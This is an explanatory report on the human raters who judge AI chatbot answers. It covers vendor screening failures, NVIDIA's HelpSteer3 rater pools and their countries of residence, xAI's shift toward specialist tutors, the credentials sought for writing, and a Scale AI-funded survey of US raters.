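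Vendors have good reason to keep long registers of approved workers, because they owe contractors nothing for idle time and a surplus means that somebody will always take a task quickly. One worker told Bianet that the workforce on her project tripled while her own work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. An outsider who knew only the number of active workers could not have worked out how much rating each of them did.

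Many of these people aren't raters. Mercor's contractors also write rubrics, invent company documents and record their voices. A count of the people who worked on one dataset, such as the roughly 6,400 who rated answers for NVIDIA, is much more useful because it includes only raters.

### How screening fails

The best-documented failure involves Scale AI's work for Google. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents about Bulba Experts, a programme that Scale AI was supposed to staff with experts in relevant fields. According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors submitted large amounts of material described in the documents as spam between March 2023 and April 2024: gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot.

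A former manager who reviewed this work told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. Scale AI's allocation team once sent 800 spammers to the manager's group. Many spammers still got paid, and some whom Scale AI had removed came back using a VPN, which hides a connection's location. Scale AI also told staff to reject or remove people from certain countries, and advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect AI-written text.

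Scale AI replied that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This does not really contradict the main finding, because a company can receive a great deal of spam and still filter it out. How much spam got through is unclear. Landymore wonders whether spam could explain the errors in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence that any of it reached Google's models. The claim about degrees rests on former workers' memories. The events date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show how Scale AI screens people now.

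Spam is harder to catch in ratings than in written answers, because a supervisor can easily spot a gibberish paragraph but a random click on "Response 2 is better" looks the same as an honest one. Vendors can ask several people to judge the same item, which works well if spammers are rare. Suppose an honest rater picks the correct answer about the rolling ball 90% of the time and a spammer picks at random. If three raters judge independently, the majority will be right 97% of the time when all three are honest, 90% when one is a spammer, 70% when two are and 50% when all three are. So 800 spammers would do more damage in one group than scattered across many.

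The same method also fails when raters secretly ask the same chatbot, because their answers will agree and the developer will pay human prices for AI ratings. Mercor forbids contractors to use AI and told Mint that it had caught some doing so. A retail expert in Dzieza's report turned off the monitoring software and asked three chatbots for help after Mercor cut her target time per task from eight hours to three and a half. She was a real expert who had passed the screening, so a stricter check of her identity or CV would not have prevented this.

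Account owners can undermine screening by lending, renting or selling an account that has passed every test to somebody who could not pass those tests. A check at sign-up confirms who opened the account but not who is using it a month later. The new user can use a VPN to appear to be in the owner's country. When a vendor stops accepting applicants from a country, honest and capable people there also have a reason to use someone else's account. Figures on where raters live are therefore only as reliable as the vendor's location checks.

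Vendors could check faces and screens throughout the work, but they would have to collect more sensitive information about each rater. Workers sued Mercor in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers, according to Bianet. Recordings like these could help an impostor pass the checks that vendors collect them for.

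## How are raters divided into writing, STEM, coding and language groups?

A rater who passes a vendor's screening may still lack the knowledge or language that a particular item requires, such as mechanics or Korean. Developers and vendors therefore divide raters into pools, groups admitted to one kind of task, but they have no standard way to do this. NVIDIA divided raters by subject and language, while GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, divides them by rank. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, separates generalists from specialists and has changed how many of each it wants.

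### NVIDIA's four pools

NVIDIA has published the most detail. Wang and colleagues split the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference into four subsets, each with its own pool.

| Pool | Comparisons | Share | Vendor | Entry requirement | Raters skip tasks that need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | Scale AI | no subject requirement | coding, or a language other than English |
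| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | Scale AI | a degree in a relevant subject | coding, or a language other than English |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Scale AI | work experience in software engineering | a language other than English |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Translated | fluency in the language | coding, or a language other than English and the one being rated |

More than 6,400 people took part, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many belonged to each pool. With three to five raters per comparison, the average person judged roughly 19 to 32 of the published comparisons. The work was probably spread much more widely than in Anthropic's 2022 project, where about 20 people produced most of the early data, although a few raters may have judged far more than the average.

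The requirements are looser than the word "specialist" suggests. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about written feedback from the same four kinds of rater, gives an undergraduate degree in a related field as an example of a qualification. A biologist and a physicist might both meet that standard, but the physicist is far more likely to notice that an answer about a rolling ball leaves out the energy of its spin. The Code subset covers 14 programming languages, from Python (38.2% of items) to Bash (1.0%), but the requirement does not mention any of them, so a web developer could qualify and then receive a question about Rust. Scale AI may have matched people to tasks more closely, but the published requirements did not oblige it to.

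The Multilingual subset covers 13 languages unevenly. Chinese accounts for 30.2%, or about 2,400 comparisons, and Indonesian for 2.1%, or about 170. Raters had to explain their choices in English whatever language they were judging, so people who speak only Korean, for example, could not rate Korean answers, even though they are obvious users of a Korean chatbot.

In its instructions, NVIDIA also assumes that users read English. If a chatbot answers a Chinese prompt in English, raters take two points off its clarity score, which runs from 1 to 5. If it answers in Japanese, they take off four. The smaller penalty for English makes sense for a user who is bilingual, like the raters, but a user who reads only Chinese couldn't use either answer.

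Raters in the Multilingual pool are generalists who must be fluent in a particular language but don't need a degree. If a student asks about the rolling ball in Korean, the rater has to be fluent in Korean but may know no physics.

### The rules for skipping a task

Some prompts end up in the wrong subset, so NVIDIA asks raters to look for them. A rater who finds one flags it with the reason and does not rate it.

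Raters in the General, STEM and Code pools flag any task that requires fluency in a language other than English. A few foreign words are acceptable if the rater could look them up. NVIDIA's example is "Can you speak French, mon ami?", which an English-speaking rater should judge as usual. Multilingual raters have a similar flag for languages other than English and the one they were hired for. They can still rate a prompt written in English, such as a request for the story of Hansel and Gretel in German.

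Raters outside the Code pool flag tasks that involve writing or understanding code, unless the code is trivial. They can rate answers to a question about the main differences between Python and C++, because it needs only general knowledge of computing. But if either answer contains a substantial piece of code, they must skip the task.

Under NVIDIA's guidelines, a flagged task can go unrated, and they do not mention passing it to a more suitable pool of raters. If a prompt asked in German for a Python function, a Code rater would skip it because it is in German, and a German-speaking rater would skip it because it needs Python. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset therefore has no coding prompts in languages other than English, although many programmers work in other languages.

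Raters have no flag for lacking scientific knowledge. A General rater who receives the question about the ball is supposed to judge it, using a search engine if necessary. NVIDIA has no pool for medicine, law or finance, because raters in all four pools skip requests for advice in those fields. Its pools therefore leave out some of the industry's best-paid specialists, such as the doctors and finance professionals whom Mercor and xAI recruit.

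### The General pool is not a writing pool

None of the four pools was recruited to judge writing. The General pool is the closest published match, and the letter to the furniture shop would go to it. Wang and colleagues give "writing a story" as an example of a General prompt, but the pool also rates answers to factual questions and to computing questions that don't need code.

Wang and colleagues searched the reasons raters wrote for their choices, looking for words connected with correctness, such as "accurate", "wrong" and "missing". They found at least one in 49.4% of the reasons from General raters, compared with 62.4% for STEM and 55.1% for Code. Correctness evidently matters in a good deal of General work, but the count is a rough guide because a rater could also write that a letter is "missing" a request for a replacement table, which has little to do with facts.

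Data on the General pool, such as the countries where its raters live, therefore describe people who judge all kinds of everyday English prompts, including writing. The data may not apply to the novelists and screenwriters other companies recruit.

### Google's ranks

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, divides its raters by rank. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces part of a Guardian investigation in which workers described "generalist raters" and better-paid "super raters". These titles are a much poorer guide to a person's skills than NVIDIA's categories. One rater described highly educated colleagues as "people with expertise who are doing a lot of great writing work", but neither title refers to writing.

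Google has also told these workers to rate prompts outside their knowledge. GlobalLogic's contractors could previously skip prompts that required specialised expertise, according to TechTwisted's *Google Contractors Required to Rate Gemini AI Responses Beyond Their Expertise*, which repeats a TechCrunch report based on internal documents. The revised guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

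Android Authority reports that Google defended the practice by saying it wants feedback on a wide range of factors. This is partly fair, because someone who can't do the mechanics can still tell whether an answer about the ball is well organised, polite and in the right language.

Raters who don't know the subject are a problem when the better-presented answer is wrong. The long, wrong answer about the ball is better in every way that a rater without physics knowledge can judge. If Google collects a separate mark for each quality, it can ignore that rater's mark for correctness and keep the rest, but it can't do this with a single overall choice between two answers. NVIDIA's General raters had much the same problem with science questions, although NVIDIA let them skip code.

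### xAI's turn from generalists to specialists

On Friday 12 September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 people from the data annotation team that trained Grok, its largest team, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cites Business Insider. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) reports that the team's Slack channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just above 1,000 in an evening, a drop of about a third. xAI said in an email that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day it announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including STEM, finance, medicine and safety.

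xAI described the dismissals as a change of strategy and did not claim that generalists gave poor ratings. Its tutors also categorised raw data and added context to it, so many of the lost jobs may have had little to do with comparing answers.

xAI is also unusual in employing so many tutors itself. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) notes that its rivals typically rely on contractors from outside firms. If one of them decided that it needed fewer generalists, a vendor would simply pause some projects, and there might be no mass dismissal for reporters to find.

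In March 2026 xAI was looking for bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). It had paused hiring specialists by early June but was advertising again by September, when its *AI Tutor* (2026) offered work to people in the humanities.

Other companies still want generalists. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that Mercor has advertised for them to check AI search results for errors. The requirements include good reasoning, strong written communication and a "quality-obsessed mindset". The mindset is harder to verify than writing ability, which can be checked with a short exercise.

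### What counts as a credential for writing?

Companies that want good judges of writing mostly look for evidence that other people have valued the applicant's own writing. They settle for this because no degree certifies taste, whereas a physics degree is decent evidence that someone can work out the speed of a rolling ball.

xAI set out its version in January 2026, in an advertisement for writing specialists headed xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026). Mint's *Elon Musk-led xAI is hiring a writing specialist to train Grok AI* summarises the requirements by genre. For fiction, xAI wanted authors with contracts from the five largest publishing houses or sales of more than 50,000 copies, and screenwriters with credits on services such as Netflix or HBO. Journalists needed at least five years' experience and bylines in outlets like the New York Times or the BBC. Game writers needed five years and a portfolio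 with branching stories. For technical and medical writing, xAI accepted experience, certificates or advanced degrees, depending on the field.

Business Novinite, a Bulgarian news site, mentions other achievements for novelists, including publication in The New Yorker and nominations for the Hugo or Nebula, two science fiction awards. It describes the fiction requirements as a combination that few people in the world could meet, but it is unclear from Mint's summary whether one achievement would be enough.

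Large sales show that many readers bought a book, perhaps because of its subject or marketing. A nomination shows that a jury or a group of fans admired it, and a byline shows that an editor accepted the work. These credentials all concern a person's own writing, but a rater has to decide which of two pieces by others is better. People who write well are probably better at this too, since writers constantly choose between versions of their own sentences. Still, some good novelists edit poorly, and there are excellent editors who have never published a novel.

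The poetry requirements are the strictest about style. xAI asked for poets who had mastered forms such as the haiku, the sonnet and the villanelle, and added, "If your publication record is primarily free verse, please do not apply." It said the job needs a deep understanding of classical forms and poetic techniques. Hiring for these forms may also make ratings more consistent. A villanelle has 19 lines and two refrains that return in fixed places, so two raters can check whether a chatbot has written one and will usually agree. They have much less to check in free verse. But a pool with no free-verse poets is poorly qualified to judge a large part of modern poetry.

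xAI also insisted on proof that it could look up. xAI's *Writing Specialist*, another copy of the advertisement, asks for web addresses, book numbers or award sites. Applicants who rely on confidential work or on claims that xAI can't verify face automatic rejection and a ban on future applications. After the trouble that Scale AI had with unchecked degrees, this is a sensible precaution. It also shuts out ghostwriters, who may write superbly under other people's names, and people whose main experience is rating answers under a confidentiality agreement.

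None of this helps much with the letter to the furniture shop. A poet has no obvious advantage in judging how a shop manager will take a blunt complaint, and may well be worse at it than someone with three years at a customer service desk. The advertisement did have categories for copywriting and web writing, which are closer to everyday prose. A day later, xAI also advertised for a tutor in "Style, Taste & Aesthetics" (*Model Behavior Tutor*, 2026), so employers evidently recruit for taste even though universities don't award degrees in it.

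A company can instead test how well applicants rate. For the first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, NVIDIA required people to complete a training course and pass preliminary assignments before joining. An examiner can mark an applicant's choices on physics questions against the right answers, but for letter writing somebody has to decide in advance which choices are right, so the test selects people who share the examiner's taste. This may suit a developer that has a house style in mind, but it is a poor way to find out what the public likes.

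### From comparing answers to writing them

Companies increasingly ask raters to write text as well as choose between texts, partly because a choice contains so little information. A rater who prefers the short answer about the ball tells the developer which answer is better, but not which line of the other answer is wrong or how to fix it.

In NVIDIA's companion paper, Wang and colleagues asked raters to write 50 to 250 words about how helpful each answer was. Other people then edited some answers to address the criticisms. The team left out answers that most raters had found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, and those that most had found not helpful at all, because they needed rewriting from scratch.

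NVIDIA used this work to train one model to criticise answers and another to revise them. Wang and colleagues built a system for open-ended requests, where no program can check the result. One model drafts an answer, another criticises it and a third edits it. The system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard in March 2025, slightly ahead of two leading models of the time.

All four kinds of rater supplied feedback, and the dataset contains edited answers from each subset, but not in the same proportions.

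| Subset | Share of answers with feedback | Share of edited answers | Average change in length after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 45.7% | 33.5% | +34 characters |
| STEM | 12.0% | 8.3% | −28 characters |
| Code | 22.5% | 24.5% | +782 characters |
| Multilingual | 19.8% | 33.7% | −91 characters |

Editing code seems to have involved the most new writing. Wang and colleagues think editors were adding comments and explanations, or making programs work in situations the original answer didn't cover, such as on a different operating system. This takes more skill than telling which of two programs is better.

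Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In the General and STEM subsets, these bad edits made answers 122 characters shorter on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors were deleting text because it is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had the tasks redone.

Raters contribute more when they write a model answer, because they start from nothing. A rubric extends their contribution further, because an AI judge can apply it to thousands of answers they never see. For the rolling ball, a physicist might award five points for the correct speed, three for including the energy of the spin and two for clear steps. The short correct answer would get 8 out of 10 even if its steps were hard to follow, while the long wrong one would get only the 2 points for clear steps, because the rubric gives no points for headings.

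The rubric for the letter depends more on opinion. Suppose its author awards three points for describing the broken leg, three for asking for a replacement, one for staying under 200 words and three for courtesy. A short, blunt letter gets 7, and a long, courteous one that exceeds the limit gets 9. Without the points for courtesy, the blunt letter would win by 7 to 6. The author's taste therefore decides the result, and the AI judge applies it to every letter it marks. In NVIDIA's comparisons, at least two other people judged the same pair and could outvote an eccentric rater. A rubric written by one person lacks that protection unless somebody else reviews it.

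Recruitment advertisements suggest that it is mainly specialists who are asked to supply problems or writing as well as evaluate answers. CBS News describes a Mercor listing for psychiatry experts who would design clinical scenarios and evaluate a model's answers. xAI's *Medicine Tutor* role includes selecting complex problems from advanced fields of medicine, and the company's writing specialists were to "create" writing as well as evaluate it. Mercor's advertisement for generalists, which mentions search results and errors, is closer to the older work of judging a model's output.

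This division makes sense because the more a company asks raters to write, the more it needs people who already know the subject. A careful generalist with a search engine can often work out which of two answers to a problem is correct, but would struggle to invent an equally difficult new problem and list what a good solution must contain.

The division isn't strict, however. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week on Mercor projects, told CBS News that she looks at structure, characterisation and clunky transitions, as she might with a student's work. Katya moved from a Mercor project that produced rubrics and ideal answers to one where she judged chatbots' replies.

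## Which countries do raters for each kind of task live in?

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference project, more than half of the raters for general and scientific answers lived in the United States, but only a quarter of the raters for code did. Over a third of the code raters lived in India or Egypt. The raters for answers in languages other than English were spread much more evenly, with no more than 13% in any one country.

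Wang and colleagues list each pool's shares by country. The table shows the larger groups, in per cent.

| Where raters lived | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3 | 58.9 | 25.3 | 5.6 |
| United Kingdom | 16.9 | 17.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Canada | 10.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Australia | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Philippines | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | none |
| India | 2.8 | 2.5 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
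| Mexico | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Egypt | under 0.05 | none | 15.4 | none |
| Palestinian territories | none | none | 4.7 | none |
| China | none | none | none | 12.9 |
| South Korea | under 0.05 | none | under 0.05 | 7.1 |
| Taiwan | none | none | under 0.05 | 6.0 |
| Everywhere else | 2.7 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 59.5 |

The original list has a few errors. Britain appears twice in the Multilingual column, as GB and as UK, with 2.1% each. The column adds up to 100.5% with both lines and 98.4% with only one, so they are probably separate groups of raters, and the table here combines them. Greece also appears twice, and the codes CB and HG don't belong to any country. Wang and colleagues report 77 countries and regions, but they count every line in the list, including the duplicates, so the true figure is 75 at most.

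These are places of residence, unlike the nationalities that OpenAI published for InstructGPT. A Filipino living in London would count under the United Kingdom.

Wang and colleagues don't state whether each country's share is of the people or of the ratings they made. In each of the four pools, at least one country has some raters but less than 0.05% of the total. If the shares are of people, each pool must have more than 2,000 raters, because one person would be at least 0.05% of any smaller pool. The four pools would then add up to more than 8,000, but only about 6,400 people took part. So either many people worked in more than one pool, or the shares are of ratings. If they are of ratings, a few very busy raters could account for much of a country's share.

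### How far apart are the pools?

For the General and Code pools to have the same mix of countries, 57.3% of the raters in one pool would have to move to another country. This figure is the sum of the differences for every country with a larger share of General than of Code. The United States accounts for 32.0 points, with 57.3% of General and 25.3% of Code. The United Kingdom adds 13.5 points, Canada 4.0, Australia 3.0, Mexico 2.1, the Philippines 2.0, Malaysia and New Zealand 0.3 each, and Ireland 0.1. The total equals the American share of General by coincidence.

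So about 57 of every 100 General raters would have to move. More than half of them would go to India or Egypt.

In symbols, if p and q are a country's shares of the two pools, the measure is

D = ½ × Σ |p − q|

where Σ means adding up over all countries. The formula halves the sum because every move counts twice, once in the country that loses a rater and once in the country that gains one.

The country shares for General and STEM differ by only 4.8 points in total, so D is 2.4%. The largest differences are 1.6 points for the United States and 1.1 for the Philippines. D is 57.6% for STEM and Code, almost exactly the same as for General and Code, and about 84% for General and Multilingual.

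A second measure, the effective number of countries, describes how concentrated a single pool is:

N = 1 / Σ p²

The sum of the countries' squared shares is the chance that two raters picked at random live in the same country. For the General pool, the United States contributes 0.573², or 0.328, the United Kingdom 0.029, Canada 0.012 and all the other countries together 0.004. The sum is about 0.372. Dividing 1 by 0.372 gives 2.7, so although General raters lived in 22 countries, the pool is about as concentrated as one split equally among two or three countries.

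The same calculation gives 2.6 for STEM and 7.2 for Code, whose raters lived in 60 countries. It gives 21 for Multilingual, whether or not the duplicate lines for Britain and Greece are combined.

These differences affect who judges a particular answer. NVIDIA keeps three ratings for each comparison. Suppose the shares count ratings and a rater's country doesn't affect which General items they receive. Then for about 71% of General items, such as the two letters to the furniture shop, all three ratings would come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland. For code, the figure would be about 5%.

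### Why did a science degree make so little difference?

Scale AI required a relevant degree for STEM raters but no subject qualification for General raters, yet the two groups live in almost the same mix of countries. The most likely reason is that many people worked in both.

The way the project sorted its prompts supports this. In their companion paper, Wang and colleagues explain that they left Scale AI to separate the STEM prompts from the General ones because STEM is such a broad term. Scale AI sorted the prompts by hand and sent the scientific ones to suitable specialists. It could easily have found those specialists by looking for relevant degrees among people it had already recruited for English-language work, without recruiting anywhere new.

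The two pools are also more alike than separate recruitment would normally make them. If Scale AI had drawn two separate groups of 1,000 people at random from a population with the General pool's mix of countries, the groups would typically differ by about 4% through chance alone, but the actual difference is 2.4%. This is some evidence that the pools share members, though it isn't proof, because very large pools could match this closely without any overlap.

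It seems less likely that Scale AI searched separately for scientists and happened to find them in the same places. India has many science graduates but supplied only 2.5% of the STEM pool. Its share should have been much larger if the supply of qualified people determined where STEM raters lived.

Wang and colleagues also list the locations of the people who edited answers after raters had criticised them. These editors belonged to separate pools, and the locations of their General and STEM groups differed by about 16%. So General and STEM workers can come from different places, even within one project.

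### Why did coding move the work abroad?

The amount of English each task requires may explain the difference. The six mainly English-speaking countries named above supplied 89% of the General pool and 90% of the STEM pool, but only 36% of the Code pool. A rater needs strong English to judge the tone of a letter, but less to check whether a Python function works.

Code raters also had to read prompts and explain their choices in English. G2i's *Software Engineer for AI Training Data (Python)*, a recruiter's advertisement for people to compare and write code, calls for "complete fluency" in English. Many educated people in the Philippines and India work in English, yet the two countries together supplied only 6% of the General pool, which suggests that good English was not enough for General work.

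The editors' locations are even harder to explain this way. About 44% of the people who edited General answers lived in Mexico, compared with 2.8% of those who rated them. Editing English prose surely requires at least as much English as choosing between two English answers.

Lower wages give vendors a clear reason to recruit coders abroad. Scale AI adjusts pay for regional living costs, according to Wang and colleagues. G2i offered $50 an hour in the United States, $28.70 in Brazil, $25.55 in the Philippines, $22.05 in Egypt and $35 in other countries. But wages alone cannot explain the pattern, because General work would also be cheaper in the Philippines or India, yet it mostly stayed in richer countries. Vendors might accept the higher cost if their clients wanted American or British judges of prose.

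The supply of engineers explains some of India's share, but not the rest of the list. The Palestinian territories, with a population of about five million, supplied 4.7% of the Code pool, more than the United Kingdom. Together with Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, they supplied about 24%, nearly as much as the United States. A regional recruitment drive or word of mouth seems a likelier explanation than a search for engineers regardless of location.

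### Vendors decide which countries are open

Scale AI's own rules fit the figures better. Outlier is the company's main platform for rating work, and its *Working Location Policy* (2024) makes generative AI projects available only in "limited countries", a list that may change from project to project. Outlier may ask workers to prove where they live with a government identity document, and they can then work only from that country.

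Outlier's advertisements list different eligible countries for different skills. *AI Training for Geography*, which included ranking AI answers, was open to people with a relevant degree living in the United States, Puerto Rico, Canada, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Argentina. *Coding Expertise Sought for AI Training* accepted people only from Brazil, Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines, and offered an average of about $10 an hour for its first tier of coders. *Software Developer Expertise for AI Training* was open only to residents of India.

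The places on the geography list account for 92% of NVIDIA's General pool, 93% of its STEM pool and 98% of the people who edited General answers, but only 40% of its Code pool. Mexico is on the list, so its sudden appearance among the editors could have happened just because Scale AI shifted its recruiting among the listed places.

The match is suggestive, but these advertisements were not specifically for NVIDIA's project. The geography advertisement is undated, though a copy of the coding advertisement stayed on another jobs site until January 2025, a few months after NVIDIA's project began. Wang and colleagues don't name the platform their raters used. Scale AI can't have applied the geography list strictly to this project, because about 6% of General raters lived in India or the Philippines.

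The vendor seems to decide where people can apply, but local wages and networks influence how many do. The coding advertisement listed Egypt, Brazil, Colombia and the Philippines on the same terms, but Egypt supplied 15.4% of NVIDIA's code raters and the other three together supplied 2.7%. Brazil has a much larger population than Egypt, so the number of potential applicants cannot fully explain the difference. The same dollar rate may be more attractive in Egypt, where local pay is generally lower. Scale AI may also have advertised more heavily there.

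### When a vendor closes a country

Scale AI had run an older platform, Remotasks, since 2017. The Pulitzer Center describes it as an attempt to build a global pool of workers. In *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), the company said employees and contractors around the world supported its RLHF work and other model training. Six months later, it cut off workers in several countries.

Remotasks closed to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024, according to Gold in Computerworld, who cited an investigation by the news site Rest of World. Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, reported on 13 March that Kenyans could no longer use it. Their tasks had included copywriting, AI model training, and labelling images and other media. Okinyi (2024), who had worked for Remotasks in Nairobi and interviewed others who lost their accounts, writes in *Impact of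 Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* that thousands of accounts in African countries were closed.

The reasons for the closures are disputed. CBS News reported that the Kenyan closure came as workers began to complain publicly about unpaid work. Scale AI acknowledged to AFP that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said it closed workers' accounts because they had broken its rules. It also said it had paid for all completed tasks. Rule-breaking could explain many individual closures, but it is a poor explanation for shutting out whole countries at once.

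NVIDIA's ratings began around August 2024, about five months after these closures. None of the raters in Scale AI's three pools lived in Nigeria, Kenya or Pakistan. In the Multilingual pool, which Translated recruited, Kenya and Nigeria each supplied 0.6% of raters and Pakistan supplied none. Pakistan's absence from the Code pool is especially striking because India and Bangladesh, also in South Asia, supplied 23% of that pool. A shortage of English speakers or programmers could hardly explain why Pakistan supplied no raters.

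This is the clearest sign that a vendor's decisions can affect where raters live more than skill does. It doesn't prove that the Remotasks closures caused the gaps, because Scale AI may have had separate rules for NVIDIA's project.

Companies accept raters from different sets of countries. Outlier supports 61 countries, according to Techpoint Africa. G2i accepted applicants from the United States, Canada and most of Latin America and Europe, but only some countries in Africa and Asia. Handshake AI's *Working on projects from outside the United States* lists data security and legal compliance among the reasons for its rules on where people may work, so a company can exclude a country for reasons unrelated to the quality of its raters.

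### Raters in China, and raters of Chinese

Unlike the other pools, the Multilingual pool began with a set of languages, which NVIDIA chose roughly in proportion to the prompts it had in each. Translated then needed people fluent in those languages, so the pool was bound to be less concentrated in a few countries than the others. Its 21 effective countries mostly reflect NVIDIA's choice of languages.

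The language of a task doesn't determine where its raters live. About 6% of the Multilingual comparisons are in Russian, but Russia isn't on the list of countries, so Russian speakers in other countries must have rated them. Benin, a small French-speaking country in West Africa, supplied 2.1% of the pool, compared with 5.0% from France. The United States supplied 5.6%, though none of the 13 languages was English.

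Chinese accounts for 30.2% of the comparisons, but only 21.4% of the raters lived in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. If these shares count ratings, more than a quarter of the Chinese ratings probably came from people living elsewhere, such as in Singapore or the United States.

About 60% of the raters in those three places lived in mainland China and 40% in Taiwan or Hong Kong, although Taiwan and Hong Kong together have only about 2% of the combined population. When selecting the prompts, Wang and colleagues did not distinguish between simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and traditional ones, which are usual in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A model trained on these ratings could therefore learn more from raters in Taiwan and Hong Kong than their share of the population would suggest. Translated may have matched raters to the right script later, but this would not change the share of raters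 from each place.

These raters worked for NVIDIA, an American developer, so their locations reveal very little about where the people who rate answers for Chinese chatbots live. Alibaba gives few details about how it selects raters for its Qwen models, and there is no table of Chinese developers' raters by country to compare with NVIDIA's. Chinese developers may well hire mostly at home, where they can find plenty of native speakers, but they may begin to hire more widely, since Mercor is seeking customers among them.

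### Does the rest of the industry look like this?

The largest count by country comes from Deel, an international hiring and payroll company. Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, reports that more than 70,000 people worked as AI trainers for over 600 organisations by the end of 2025. Of these, 58% were in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines, 2.1% in Canada and 1.7% in Kenya.

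Deel's category is much broader than NVIDIA's General pool, although their American shares are very similar. It includes mathematicians, doctors, translators and software testers as well as generalists, and some of them label data instead of judging answers. It is fairer to compare Deel's category with NVIDIA's four pools combined. Weighting each pool by its number of comparisons gives the United States about 40% of the ratings, the United Kingdom 11%, Canada 8%, India 6% and the Philippines 2%. This assumes that NVIDIA's country shares count ratings rather than raters, or that raters in each country did equal amounts of work.

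On these figures, a larger share of Deel's workforce than of NVIDIA's is in the United States. The difference could come from the mix of tasks, because a project with more code would have a smaller American share. It could also come from which companies use Deel, since Cunningham's data comes from Deel's own platform and leaves out vendors that pay their workers another way. Deel doesn't break down its countries by specialism, so we can't check whether its coders are more likely than its generalists to live in India or Egypt.

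In both counts, the United States has by far the largest share. Because 58% of Deel's workers are there, Deel's effective number of countries can't be above 3, however widely the other workers are spread. Kenya has 1.7% of Deel's trainers, or about 1,200 people, but none of Scale AI's raters for NVIDIA. Kenyans were evidently still finding AI training work after Remotasks closed there, though not in these three pools.

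Any count of raters by country may overstate the share in rich countries. Companies pay according to local rates, so people in poorer countries have a reason to buy accounts that appear to belong to someone in a richer one, as AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes. If 5% of the General raters NVIDIA lists in the United States actually lived elsewhere, the American share would be 54.4% instead of 57.3%. False locations could explain the whole gap between General and Code only if more than half of the General raters listed in the United States lived elsewhere.

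## What education, jobs and pay do raters have?

The most detailed recent survey of raters' education and jobs covers only the United States, which has the largest share of raters. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, surveyed 914 US workers on Outlier in October 2025. The results came out that December as Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). Scale AI owns Outlier and paid for the study, and Oxford Economics consulted the company when preparing the questions.

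### Scale AI's survey of its own raters

Of the respondents, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42% of the US workforce. About a third (32%) had a master's or professional degree as their highest qualification, and 9% had a doctorate, while none of the raters OpenAI surveyed in 2022 had one. Women made up 58% and men 39%. About two-thirds were White, 14% Asian, 13% Black and 9% Hispanic or Latino, with some people in more than one category. Only 6% were under 25, and 35% were 45 or older.

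Oxford Economics emphasises that 94% of respondents had other professional or educational activities, but this counts everyone except the 6% who chose "none of the above", including retired people, full-time carers and people whose other work was also freelance. Half had a more conventional job or business: 23% worked full-time elsewhere, 12% worked part-time and 15% worked for themselves. Another 25% had only other freelance work, and more than six in ten of them were looking for a job.

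Among Outlier raters with another job or business, 19% worked in education and training and 16% in arts, design, entertainment or media, compared with 9% in computing and mathematics.

More than half the respondents (54%) usually spent under 20 hours a week on Outlier, including onboarding and research. But if everyone worked the midpoint of the range they chose, and those in the top range worked 45 hours, the 47% who worked 20 hours or more would account for about three quarters of all the hours. Nearly three quarters of the people with full-time jobs worked under 20 hours, so their share of the ratings is probably smaller than their 23% share of the respondents. More than a tenth of the freelancers and full-time carers worked over 40 hours. As with Anthropic's raters in 2022, a count of people is a poor guide to who produced most of the ratings.

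Respondents also named the one domain to which they had contributed most.

| Domain | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Language | 21% |
| Creative writing | 18% |
| Generalist projects | 13% |
| Biology | 6% |
| Technical writing | 5% |
| Mathematics | 5% |
| Coding | 4% |
| Voice and audio | 3% |
| Rubrics | 3% |
| Design | 2% |
| Data science | 2% |
| Others | 18% |

Language and the two kinds of writing add up to 44%, while biology, mathematics, coding and data science add up to 17%. Even if every "other" domain were scientific or technical, the scientific and technical share would reach only 35%. Oxford Economics does not explain what "language" means, and it could include translation or work in Spanish as well as English prose. Without language work, writing leads by only 23% to 17%. The low figure for coding fits NVIDIA's project, where three quarters of the code raters lived outside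 the United States.

Highly educated raters don't necessarily use their education in the work. When asked which skills mattered most, 88% of respondents chose the ability to follow complex guidelines, but only 39% chose expertise in a subject such as medicine or law. One would expect this from a group that mostly does language, writing and general work.

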